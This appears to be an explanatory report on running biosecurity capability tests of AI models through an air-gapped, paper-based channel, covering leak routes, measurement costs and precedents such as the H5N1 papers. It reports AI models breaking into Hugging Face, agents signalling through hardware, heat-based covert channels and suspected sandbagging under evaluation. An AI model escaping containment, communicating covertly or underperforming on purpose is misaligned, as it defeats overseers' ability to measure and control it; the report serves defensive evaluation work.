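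The inventory covers only the copies that the team planned, but people also create copies while they work. A grader might write "fails unless step 4 is colder" on a notepad and take it home. Someone might draft the results section on an office laptop that backs up to an online service every hour. An overworked author might paste a response into an online chatbot for a summary, which alone would defeat the procedure by sending the hazardous text to another company.

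Staff should take notes only in numbered notebooks that stay in the controlled area, and write anything that quotes an uncleared response on an offline computer there. They could draft the rest of the report elsewhere, from the cleared text and scores. Searching the office computers for a few harmless but distinctive phrases from the responses might reveal a copy that someone forgot to report. It would miss handwritten copies and photographs, so unrecorded copies still pose some risk.

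### What published results reveal

A score contains very little information. A total out of 156 carries about 7 bits, and a separate mark for every question carries 156 bits. An attacker can still use a score to choose which open-weight model to download.

Marks for individual questions are more revealing. The organisers of the 2023 hackathon thought a user who could recognise a model's wrong answers would get much further. A list of the tasks a model performs correctly gives an attacker some of that ability, because it shows when to trust the model. But other researchers need the list to check the statistics. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the marks under arbitrary question numbers and give only vetted readers the key that links numbers to topics.

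Topic names can reveal that a route is feasible. The blog post compares an experiment to a yes/no question put to nature. If a report mentions that a model found a working substitute for a controlled ingredient, readers learn the answer to one of those questions without running the experiment, even if the report does not name the substitute. Anthropic withheld the details of the threats it had prioritised to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. A team can follow that example by reporting "a regulated pathogen" instead of the species, or by stating only whether the model exceeded the expert baseline.

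Withholding details can also reveal information. If a team normally names its topics and leaves one out, readers will guess that the result was alarming. The team should therefore choose the level of detail before testing begins and use it for every model, whatever the results.

Many public documents name the pathogens and chemicals that worry governments, so removing a well-known name from a table protects very little and makes the evaluation harder to use. Vagueness is easier to justify for unusual routes and specific steps, where the evaluators may be the first to say in public that something works. Even if they report only that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the vaguest result that is still useful, attackers learn that the model is worth trying. Policymakers need that result, so evaluators have to accept this leak.

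### What the questions reveal

For an open-weight model, the prompt can be almost as sensitive as the response. Anyone who has the model can enter the same prompt and get a similar answer, which may be nearly identical if they use the same software and settings. Withholding the response makes little sense if an appendix gives the prompt, the model's version and its settings. If the team used a model with its safeguards removed, a reader might have to remove the refusals from their own copy first, but current tools make that easy.

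The questions also contain the evaluators' knowledge. OpenAI's questions about laboratory protocols draw on procedures that do not appear online, so a thief would get unpublished laboratory experience without asking a model anything. Stealing the marking guide would be worse because it gives correct answers that an expert has checked. With a model's response, the thief would have to work out which parts to believe.

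A complete set of questions shows what the evaluators consider dangerous, and a careful reader can also see what they have overlooked. If a government laboratory's list covers one way of obtaining a toxin in detail and omits another, an attacker might conclude that nobody is watching the second. Adding harmless questions would make the list less informative to a casual reader, but a specialist could probably pick them out.

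Teams can reduce these leaks by writing both the questions and the marking guides on an offline computer, so that no copies are left on the author's laptop. Only the author, the approver and the supervisor need the full list, and the operator can collect the sheets for one session at a time. Questions about harmless stand-ins would reveal even less, though a good score on a stand-in does not prove that the model can do the dangerous task. Whoever grades the responses still has to see both the question and the correct answer.

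### Signals between isolated machines

Computers with no network connection can sometimes exchange small amounts of information through unintended physical signals. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown raised this possibility on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, using heat as his example, and said he was not convinced that air gaps would be enough to contain AI models. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, traces the example to a 2015 study at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, in which researchers sent 1 to 8 bits an hour.

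At 8 bits an hour, a 24,000-bit page would take at least 125 days to leak, and at 1 bit an hour it would take 1,000. Compression shortens these times. Rinberg and colleagues cite work in which language models compressed ordinary text to about a tenth of its size, which would cut the 125 days to 12.5. The weights of Llama 3 70B would take about 16 million years at 8 bits an hour. Only very short secrets, such as a password, could leak this way within a few days.

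The 2015 study also needed favourable conditions. The machines stood no more than 40 centimetres apart, and malicious software was already running on them. In a sealed channel, the scanning computer is normally the only other machine that could receive a signal, and putting it in a different room removes that opportunity. The team can also switch the model's computer off between sessions. These precautions take almost no effort, but they cannot rule out a faster kind of signal that nobody has reported.

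Dellinger thinks the warning distracts from nearer risks. OpenAI had not been running chain-of-thought monitoring on the models that broke into Hugging Face. This monitoring uses software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Brown said in the same interview that it would have stopped the models immediately. He also argued that developers should not rely on a single technique, because any technique can fail.

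OpenAI's later tests give Brown's concern some support. According to ETV Bharat, the company announced in October that its attacking agents had found ways to communicate with each other through the hardware. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to detect models that try to collaborate. Such communication is a real concern in a data centre where many agents run side by side, but in a sealed channel with one model on one machine, the model has no other agent to communicate with. Anyone with a phone could also take out more text in a second than the heat signal could carry in months, so Dellinger's order of priorities seems right for this procedure.

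### What each step prevents

The table shows how each step of the procedure affects the four things that a sealed channel should protect. "Prevented" means that a step closes the route it controls if staff carry it out properly, though other routes may stay open. The 2026 containment failures show how much depends on staff carrying out the steps properly. The marks in the table are based on reasoning about the design.

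No step prevents hazardous text from reaching the public. Scanning protects nothing, and the digital copies it creates can make matters worse.

| Step | Hazardous text reaching the public | Theft of the weights | Leaks of the test questions | The model acting on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Reduced | Prevented over a network | Reduced | Prevented |
| Typed input | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
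| Printed output | Reduced | Prevented for a full-sized model | Untouched | Reduced |
| Scanning | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Expert screening | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |

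## What the manual procedure costs the measurement

Typing prompts and printing responses limits what a team can learn about a model as well as what can escape. The team asks fewer questions, collects fewer answers and has to leave out some kinds of test. Nobody seems to have compared the same model's scores through a sealed channel and through ordinary software, so the estimates of what is lost rely on arithmetic and on evaluations run on ordinary systems.

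### How long a benchmark takes to type

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and failed experiments in virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI company Reflection's first open-weight model, describes the test's July 2026 release. That release has 279 questions, each with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

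An operator could type only 107 of these questions, because the other 172 need an image. Describing the image in words would change the task, since part of the difficulty is reading the image. If the model accepts images, staff could bring them in on a drive that never leaves the room, but then they might as well bring in the text the same way. Reflection used only the 107 text questions and warns that its results do not apply to the whole test.

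Typing the 107 questions takes about four and a half hours, assuming 100 words a question and 40 words a minute. Some questions are probably longer, because they include up to ten statements to copy. At an average of 200 words, typing would take about nine hours. Typing each question twice to catch errors would double either figure. Repeat runs need no retyping, because software on the isolated machine can resubmit the stored prompts.

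That is tolerable for one test, but Reflection ran four tests of biological knowledge, with 503 text questions in total, and another 542 prompts to see what the models would refuse. On the same assumptions, typing all 1,045 takes about 44 hours, or 87 with double entry.

### What a smaller sample costs

A shorter list of questions saves typing but makes the score less certain. If the questions are a random sample of those the team could have asked, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The margin is widest when the score is 50 per cent.

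| Questions | Typing time, single entry | Margin at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 279 (if all were text) | 11.6 hours | 5.9 points |
| 107 | 4.5 hours | 9.5 points |
| 50 | 2.1 hours | 14 points |
| 20 | 50 minutes | 22 points |

Cutting the list from 107 questions to 50 saves less than two and a half hours of typing and adds more than four points to the margin. Typing time alone is therefore a poor reason to shorten a test, and the time experts spend reading the answers is a better one.

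A 14-point margin of error is small enough to detect a large gap. Reflection's model, Beam, scored 52 per cent on the text questions, while human experts scored 21.1 per cent. A test with 50 questions would be enough to show that difference. On a related test about human pathogens, the five best of the 13 models that Reflection compared scored within one point of each other. That test has 100 questions, far too few to establish which of the five is best. A small sealed test could show that a model is well above the experts, but it would miss a slight improvement over last year's model, the kind of gradual progress that OpenAI warned about in its gpt-oss study.

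### Long responses and repeated runs

Reading the responses takes much longer than typing the prompts. Reflection allowed each model up to 65,536 output tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) per call. At roughly four characters a token, one response could fill 87 pages of 3,000 characters. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can produce up to 128,000 tokens, which would fill about 170 pages.

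Reflection also ran every automated test three times. The 107 virology questions would therefore produce 321 responses, or about 28,000 pages if every response reached the length limit. A printer producing 40 pages a minute would need nearly 12 hours. A reader spending two minutes on each page would need about 930 hours, or roughly half a working year. Most responses are probably much shorter, but even at a tenth of the limit, each reader would need about 93 hours.

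Repeated runs are useful because a model may answer the same question differently each time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) used at least ten runs on World-Class Bio, a test of specialist knowledge that very few people have. But repeats cannot replace extra questions. On a 50-question test, three runs would leave the margin of error at 14 points if the model always gave the same answer to each question, and would cut it to 8 if every answer were a coin toss. Real models fall between these two cases.

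A team could save paper by capping the length of each response, but this may lower the score. Under Reflection's rules, a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit, so a model that needed another thousand tokens scores the same as one that can't answer at all. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* says the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound.

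### What printing only the answers loses

It would be better to let the model reason at full length and print only its final answer. Each answer in the virology test is a few letters, so all 321 would fit on about seven pages. The reasoning would stay on the isolated machine's encrypted drive.

The team would then know which answers were wrong but not why. Reflection read Beam's traces, the step-by-step records of its reasoning and actions, to find out why it averaged 27.9 per cent on one task. The task measured whether a model working as an agent could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Beam had often assumed that the evaluator would not try out the second half of its plan, so it submitted ideas that sounded plausible but earned little or no credit. From the answers alone, a reader might have concluded that Beam could not do better.

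Printing only the scores would be even riskier. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from Reflection's instructions into their answers, and the scoring software would have treated those answers as missing if the team had not corrected for it. Anyone reading the printed answers would notice the dollar signs, which the scores alone would not show.

A reasonable compromise is to print the reasoning for a random sample of responses and for any surprising failure. Reviewers have to screen these pages as carefully as the answers, because a model may work through a dangerous method and then leave it out of its answer.

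### Tools, browsing and long tasks

In another of Reflection's tasks, an agent designed DNA fragments by writing and running programs. It had up to 800 messages and two and a half hours for each attempt. If an operator carried every message by hand between the model and a separate computer, at two minutes a message, one attempt could take about 27 hours. The tools therefore have to be on the isolated side with the model.

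Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In a sealed channel, an operator could start such a run by typing one instruction in the afternoon and print a short result the next morning.

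Building the environment takes the most work. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and a setup error still gave the models more access at the start than the researchers had intended. A team that printed only "succeeded" or "failed" could easily overlook such an error.

A model on an isolated machine cannot use the live web, and how much this matters depends on the test. In the gpt-oss study, the web browser accounted for part of the gain in biology. Web search seems to have made little difference to GPT-6 Astra on World-Class Bio. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected the model's score from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent because the original run had web search switched on. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68 per cent on the same test with or without Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as coding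 agents. Isolation seems to have little effect on tests of what a model already knows.

### The biology tests for GPT-6.2

Developers are adding tests in which a model does scientific work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* highlights one benchmark in which the model uses a command line and another in which it runs experiments on a simulated system. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several new biology tests from the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing. Some of these tests would suit a sealed channel much better than others.

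Bio-Probe would be easy to run by hand. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis, so each answer is essentially a number. There is little to type because OpenAI collected only 21 results from seven academics, and the questions are worth protecting because those results are unpublished. EUREKA-Bench is harder because the model has to develop and program new methods for problems such as predicting protein stability. The isolated machine would need the data and enough computing power to run the programs.

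In a test by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory, and nobody guided the model once a run had started. To run this test, a sealed team would have to install the entire simulation in the room.

In one exercise that came fairly close to using a sealed channel, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get non-public information about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts worked in a secure environment, used short, open-ended prompts and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model showed weakness in coming up with new threats. The description that Turner quotes does not mention typed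 input or paper output, so this is a documented use of only the secure questioning and strict screening.

### Why a weak result may understate capability

The experts' verdict may be correct, but two people using minimal prompts could also have missed what the model can do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi points out that the outside evaluators disagreed. Sequitur found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and the two experts found the model weak. He suspects that the model sensed it was being evaluated and performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

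OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. But the disagreement among evaluators is weak evidence that the model was holding back, because operating a simulated laboratory and inventing a new threat are different skills. A sealed channel would make this suspicion harder to investigate if the team printed only answers, because investigators couldn't check the model's reasoning for signs of holding back.

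The effect of refusals is easier to measure. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organisations, has the same weights but refuses less. Infobae reports a test of biological risk knowledge in which OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers to each question. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and got 78.3 per cent right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and got 63.3 per cent right.

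OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, because safety training may hide what a model knows. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0 per cent, from below the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. A sealed test should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers, even when the team believes it has removed the model's safeguards.

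Asking each question only once can also understate a model's ability. On the DNA-order task, Beam's average was 27.9 per cent, but the best of its three attempts at each sequence averaged 51.6 per cent. A persistent attacker could make several attempts too, although they would need some way to recognise the best one.

Missing tools, short responses, refusals and single attempts all tend to lower a score, while a small sample makes it less certain in both directions. A high score from a sealed test is therefore good evidence of ability, but a low score only establishes a minimum. Engadget reports that AISI likewise described its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities, even though GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded every time.

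A team can estimate how much its own procedure lowers the score. It could ask a model 50 harmless questions through the sealed channel, then ask it the same questions on a connected computer with tools and repeated attempts. If the model scored 50 per cent in the first test and 60 per cent in the second, the procedure would have lowered the score by about ten percentage points. The estimate would be rough, and the loss might be different for hazardous questions, but it would help readers interpret a low score.

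### Live help and the value of full records

A sealed test can also make a model look more useful than a beginner would find it, because experts write the questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease.

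Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models did well on biology benchmarks, so written tests alone would not have fully shown how much they helped.

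This trial could not have been run through a sealed channel. Participants with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day each, and 60 per cent of these participants uploaded images. If all 77 attended, staff would have had about 1,770 prompts to handle a day. At only five minutes per prompt for typing, printing and screening, that is almost 150 hours of work for each day of the trial. The resulting delays would matter because a participant whose cell culture is dying cannot wait until the next week for advice.

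A smaller study might fit in one room if participants could read the screen. Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours each to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They would need 100 hours if they took turns on one computer. Letting them read the screen would also expose 20 more people to hazardous text before any reviewer had read it.

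Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, which is a strong claim to base on ten people per model, especially given the score of 56. The experts also left several key indicators out of the marking scheme so that the scheme itself would not be an information hazard, which made the scores a less complete measure of whether a plan would work.

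Hong and colleagues recorded the participants' chats with the models throughout their trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, used these transcripts and the participants' notebooks. It examined closely a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments that fit together and then join them in the laboratory. Choosing the fragments required only a computer, so a language model should have been able to help.

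The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them produced the correct DNA, which suggested that poor laboratory skills had stopped the other 44. However, many of the 56 had requested several fragments, some of them wrong, and the notebooks showed which ones they used. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, including four whom the original analysis had already counted as failures. Another four chose the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the laboratory step. The 12 who did were 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

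The 41 per cent is an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong fragments may also have been worse at laboratory work. But the correction matters for predictions about newer models, because better advice would change little if poor laboratory skill were the main obstacle. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

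The reanalysis appeared more than 14 months after the trial ended. If Hong and colleagues had destroyed the transcripts and notebooks once their results were finished, nobody could have made this correction. A sealed team that burns its pages and shreds its drives after the last dispute gives up the chance of a later correction. Its records may be much more dangerous to keep than advice about a harmless virus, so it cannot simply keep them as the trial did. It could leave the encrypted drive in the safe for two years, then destroy the responses and keep the approved prompts, the scores and a brief reason for each score. Later researchers could give the same prompts to newer models, though they could no longer check how the graders had interpreted the old responses.

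### Questions that suit a sealed channel

The Virology Capabilities Test mostly doesn't need a sealed channel. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, its answers are letters that need no screening, and Reflection ran the test's text questions on ordinary software. A sealed channel makes more sense for questions that only an expert can mark and whose full answers would be dangerous on an ordinary computer. The questions and answers should also be short, and few enough that the experts can read every page.

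For example, a team might ask 40 questions of 60 words each. Typing them takes an hour, or two with double entry. Three runs with two-page answers produce 240 pages. If a careful reader spends five minutes on each page, two graders and two reviewers need 80 hours in total, which is manageable for a small team. The margin of error at a 50 per cent score is about 15 points if the model answers consistently, so the team could detect only a large difference between the model and the experts.

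The team can run everything else on ordinary systems, including agent tasks with tools and large automated tests on harmless stand-ins. The sealed questions then show whether the model's general ability extends to the hazardous subject. If a model does well on the stand-ins but badly on the sealed questions, the team should check for refusals, truncated responses and typing mistakes, and read some of the reasoning, before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

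## How biosecurity and other fields handle hazardous findings

Biologists and chemists had to decide what to do with hazardous results long before AI evaluators did, and keepers of medical records have a similar problem with private information. People in these fields have tried cutting details from papers, refusing to fund dangerous experiments, restricting access to datasets and checking every result that leaves a secure computer. These measures apply at different stages of research, and a dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 shows how much the stage matters.

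### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. In 2011, two laboratories wrote up experiments in which altered forms of the virus spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, so the results suggested that a similar virus might spread among humans. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had supported both groups.

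In October 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review the manuscripts. The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the experimental data that would let someone repeat the work. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this advice unprecedented. The board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), a report from a University of Minnesota news service. It wanted cuts even in Kawaoka's paper, although Asia Research News' *Comment* notes that his modified virus was not highly pathogenic.

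The government endorsed the advice and passed it to the authors and journals. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reproduces the official press statement, dated 20 December 2011. In February 2012, the World Health Organization instead recommended full publication.

The board reviewed revised manuscripts on 29 and 30 March 2012, and this time it favoured publication. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The US health secretary accepted both recommendations on 20 April, and the papers appeared in full within a few months.

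The board gave several reasons for its reversal. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes two of them: the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air, and the data might help public health and surveillance. Kawaoka thought the board had come to better understand the work's value to public health. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he says his group was able to explain how few mutations one protein of the circulating viruses would need to support airborne spread in ferrets.

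The redaction advice lasted about three months. It is hard to tell whether the board's first judgement was wrong, because both the manuscripts and the arguments had changed by March. Kawaoka's explanation also supports either publication or redaction. If a virus is only a few mutations from spreading between mammals, there is good reason to inform surveillance laboratories, but equally good reason to worry that other readers could misuse the findings.

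As with the iGEM project on insects and crops, a small panel could easily have missed the dissent. Three reviewers drawn at random from the 18 voters would have had a 27 per cent chance of including none of the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

### Why review just before publication is weak

The viruses already existed when the board saw the manuscripts. Redaction might have discouraged other laboratories from making them, but it could not prevent an accident in the two laboratories that had them. The co-authors and the journals also had the full text, and the board's members then had to read it too.

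With the proposed cuts, the journals could still have reported that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals, and a competent virologist who knows that an experiment works has more reason to attempt it.

Redaction also creates a distribution problem. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses would have needed the missing data, so someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified and find a lawful way to send it to them. Scientific American mentions that export controls might also have affected publication. Setting up such a system takes time, and researchers with a finished paper are understandably impatient.

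The board could only advise, so its recommendation depended on the government, the authors and the journals all accepting it. A funding agency has much more influence over a project that has not begun, because it can still refuse to pay or ask for a safer design.

Early review is also imperfect, because nobody knows the results yet. Reviewers may approve a harmless-looking project that produces something alarming, or block one that would have found nothing dangerous. Checking the results before publication is still useful as a second safeguard, but relying on it alone is a mistake.

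### The present US rules on dangerous research

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use life sciences research on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, according to the dates in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. It issued more policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024. In May 2025, an executive order called for stricter rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

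The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July 2026, replaces all four earlier documents and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work on a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct agent. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the new rules focus on what the research might lead to instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens, as the earlier rules did.

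A virologist at an American university who wants federal money to study how a bird virus adapts to mammals must state in writing, before applying, whether the project falls into the banned category or could later do so. If it could, a university committee helps weigh the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If the funding agency is interested, the virologist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

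Once the project starts, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the virologist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can cost up to five years of federal life sciences funding. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of each year's declarations that a project is outside the rules. At least three quarters of these declarations are therefore not audited, so the system still depends mostly on researchers being honest.

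Publication gets much less attention. The plan can include telling a journal about the work before submitting the manuscript, and journals "could consider" stricter review than usual but don't have to. If a university turned down an experiment like Fouchier's at the proposal stage, there would be no manuscript to argue about. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments, interprets the policy as prohibiting work like both bird flu studies and the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus.

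Critics think the ban goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the microbiology society ASM, which said the ban's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) raised similar concerns about preparedness.

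The definitions also leave room for disagreement, although ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health preparedness, presents the policy as one clear standard in place of several subjective ones. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The biosecurity reviewers Greene and colleagues studied often disagreed about borderline projects, and this wording gives them little help.

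The policy also took time to come into force. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH set its own requirements. It gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance, which would put the deadline in mid-November 2026. The policy itself mentions 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, and the longer period would end in mid-January 2027.

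### What the rules mean for an AI evaluation

The policy covers a computer-designed organism if a proposal includes plans to make it. It does not ban purely computational research unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A sealed test in which evaluators question a model about a virus but make nothing in a laboratory would probably count as computational. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

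Evaluators therefore can't rely on this policy to decide which responses to release. It does list information hazards among the possible harms to society, so a funding agency could reasonably ask how a team plans to handle its printouts. A team without federal money would not have to answer. The government encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and it plans to explore further rules for private research.

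### Two AI studies that withheld the dangerous part

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported using a drug-discovery model to design poisons. The model proposed new molecules and was normally penalised for toxic ones. The researchers rewarded toxicity instead, and in less than six hours the model produced about 40,000 candidates that scored above their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic than VX.

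The researchers made none of these molecules, so the predictions remained untested. Their paper showed the structure of VX, which was already public, but left out the list of new candidates. That was sensible, because a ranked list of thousands of possible poisons would save an attacker some work. But the paper had to explain the reversed score, since that was the finding, and a chemist with a similar model could use the same method to generate another list.

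Microsoft's researchers had more options because the weakness they found could be repaired. They used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins while trying to preserve their function. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot dangerous sequences, and some of this software missed many of the rewritten versions. The researchers told the software's makers privately, and several improved their products before *Science* published the study in October 2025. The improved software still missed some of the rewritten sequences.

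The published paper could therefore warn people about a problem that was already much smaller. Vetted researchers can still get the sensitive data and software from IBBIS. Computer security researchers often follow the same order, telling a company about a flaw and publishing after it is fixed.

If a sealed test shows that a closed model will explain a dangerous step, the evaluator can wait to publish until the developer has added a filter or retrained the model. A repair to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says that developers can no longer enforce safety controls once they have released such a model. With these models, waiting for a repair would delay the warning without removing the danger, though a short delay might still help DNA suppliers or public health agencies to prepare.

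### Five levels of access to pathogen data

Some biologists want to restrict the data that future models learn from. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this kind after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Two papers in February 2026 proposed how to apply them, one in *Science* and a more technical one, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The technical paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

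| Level | Examples of data | Who gets access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses jump between species, survive outdoors or evade tests | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys and watermarks as well |
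| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people more transmissible, more virulent or resistant to treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment as well |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones | Users who have passed advance screening | Facial recognition and fuller records as well |

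The restrictions would apply only to new data. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, writes in an article on managed access that trying to redact information already online would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. She expects restrictions on new data to have more effect because most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet.

Two models trained without some viral data provide evidence that training data matters. The protein model ESM3 performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was bad at predicting how mutations affect human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. Some of the researchers behind the framework then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting unseen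 viral sequences and identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

These results show that it is not enough for a developer to leave dangerous data out of an open model, because anyone who finds the data elsewhere can train the model on it. The results also suggest that controlling the data could make some open models safer to release, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue. However, their evidence comes from specialised biological models and may not apply to a chatbot trained on thousands of textbooks.

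Many proposed protections try to catch misuse after it begins. A watermark could help officials trace a leaked dataset to the person who downloaded it, but current watermarks may not survive editing or laboratory work. Decoy records could describe realistic-looking proteins that would never fold properly, and opening one would trigger an alarm. A limit on downloads would make it harder to take the whole collection at once.

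### Objections from open science

Open data lets scientists check each other's work and build on it without asking permission. The framework's supporters accept this and want most biological data to stay open. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes their warning that restrictions should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries. This could happen because a small laboratory may lack the secure computers or administrative staff of a large university. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared secure platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs.

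Reviewing access requests also causes delays. NIH already uses committees to approve access to human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that approval can take months. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured subjects, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposed system would guarantee a deadline for each decision and an appeal to a neutral body. It would also use specific rules, such as a list of virus families and data quantities, so that two committees would treat the same dataset alike.

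An outbreak is the hardest case, because researchers everywhere need data on the virus just when that data may be most dangerous. The framework would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. This exception would have to take effect within days to be useful, and it would be hard to reverse because nobody can take back a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

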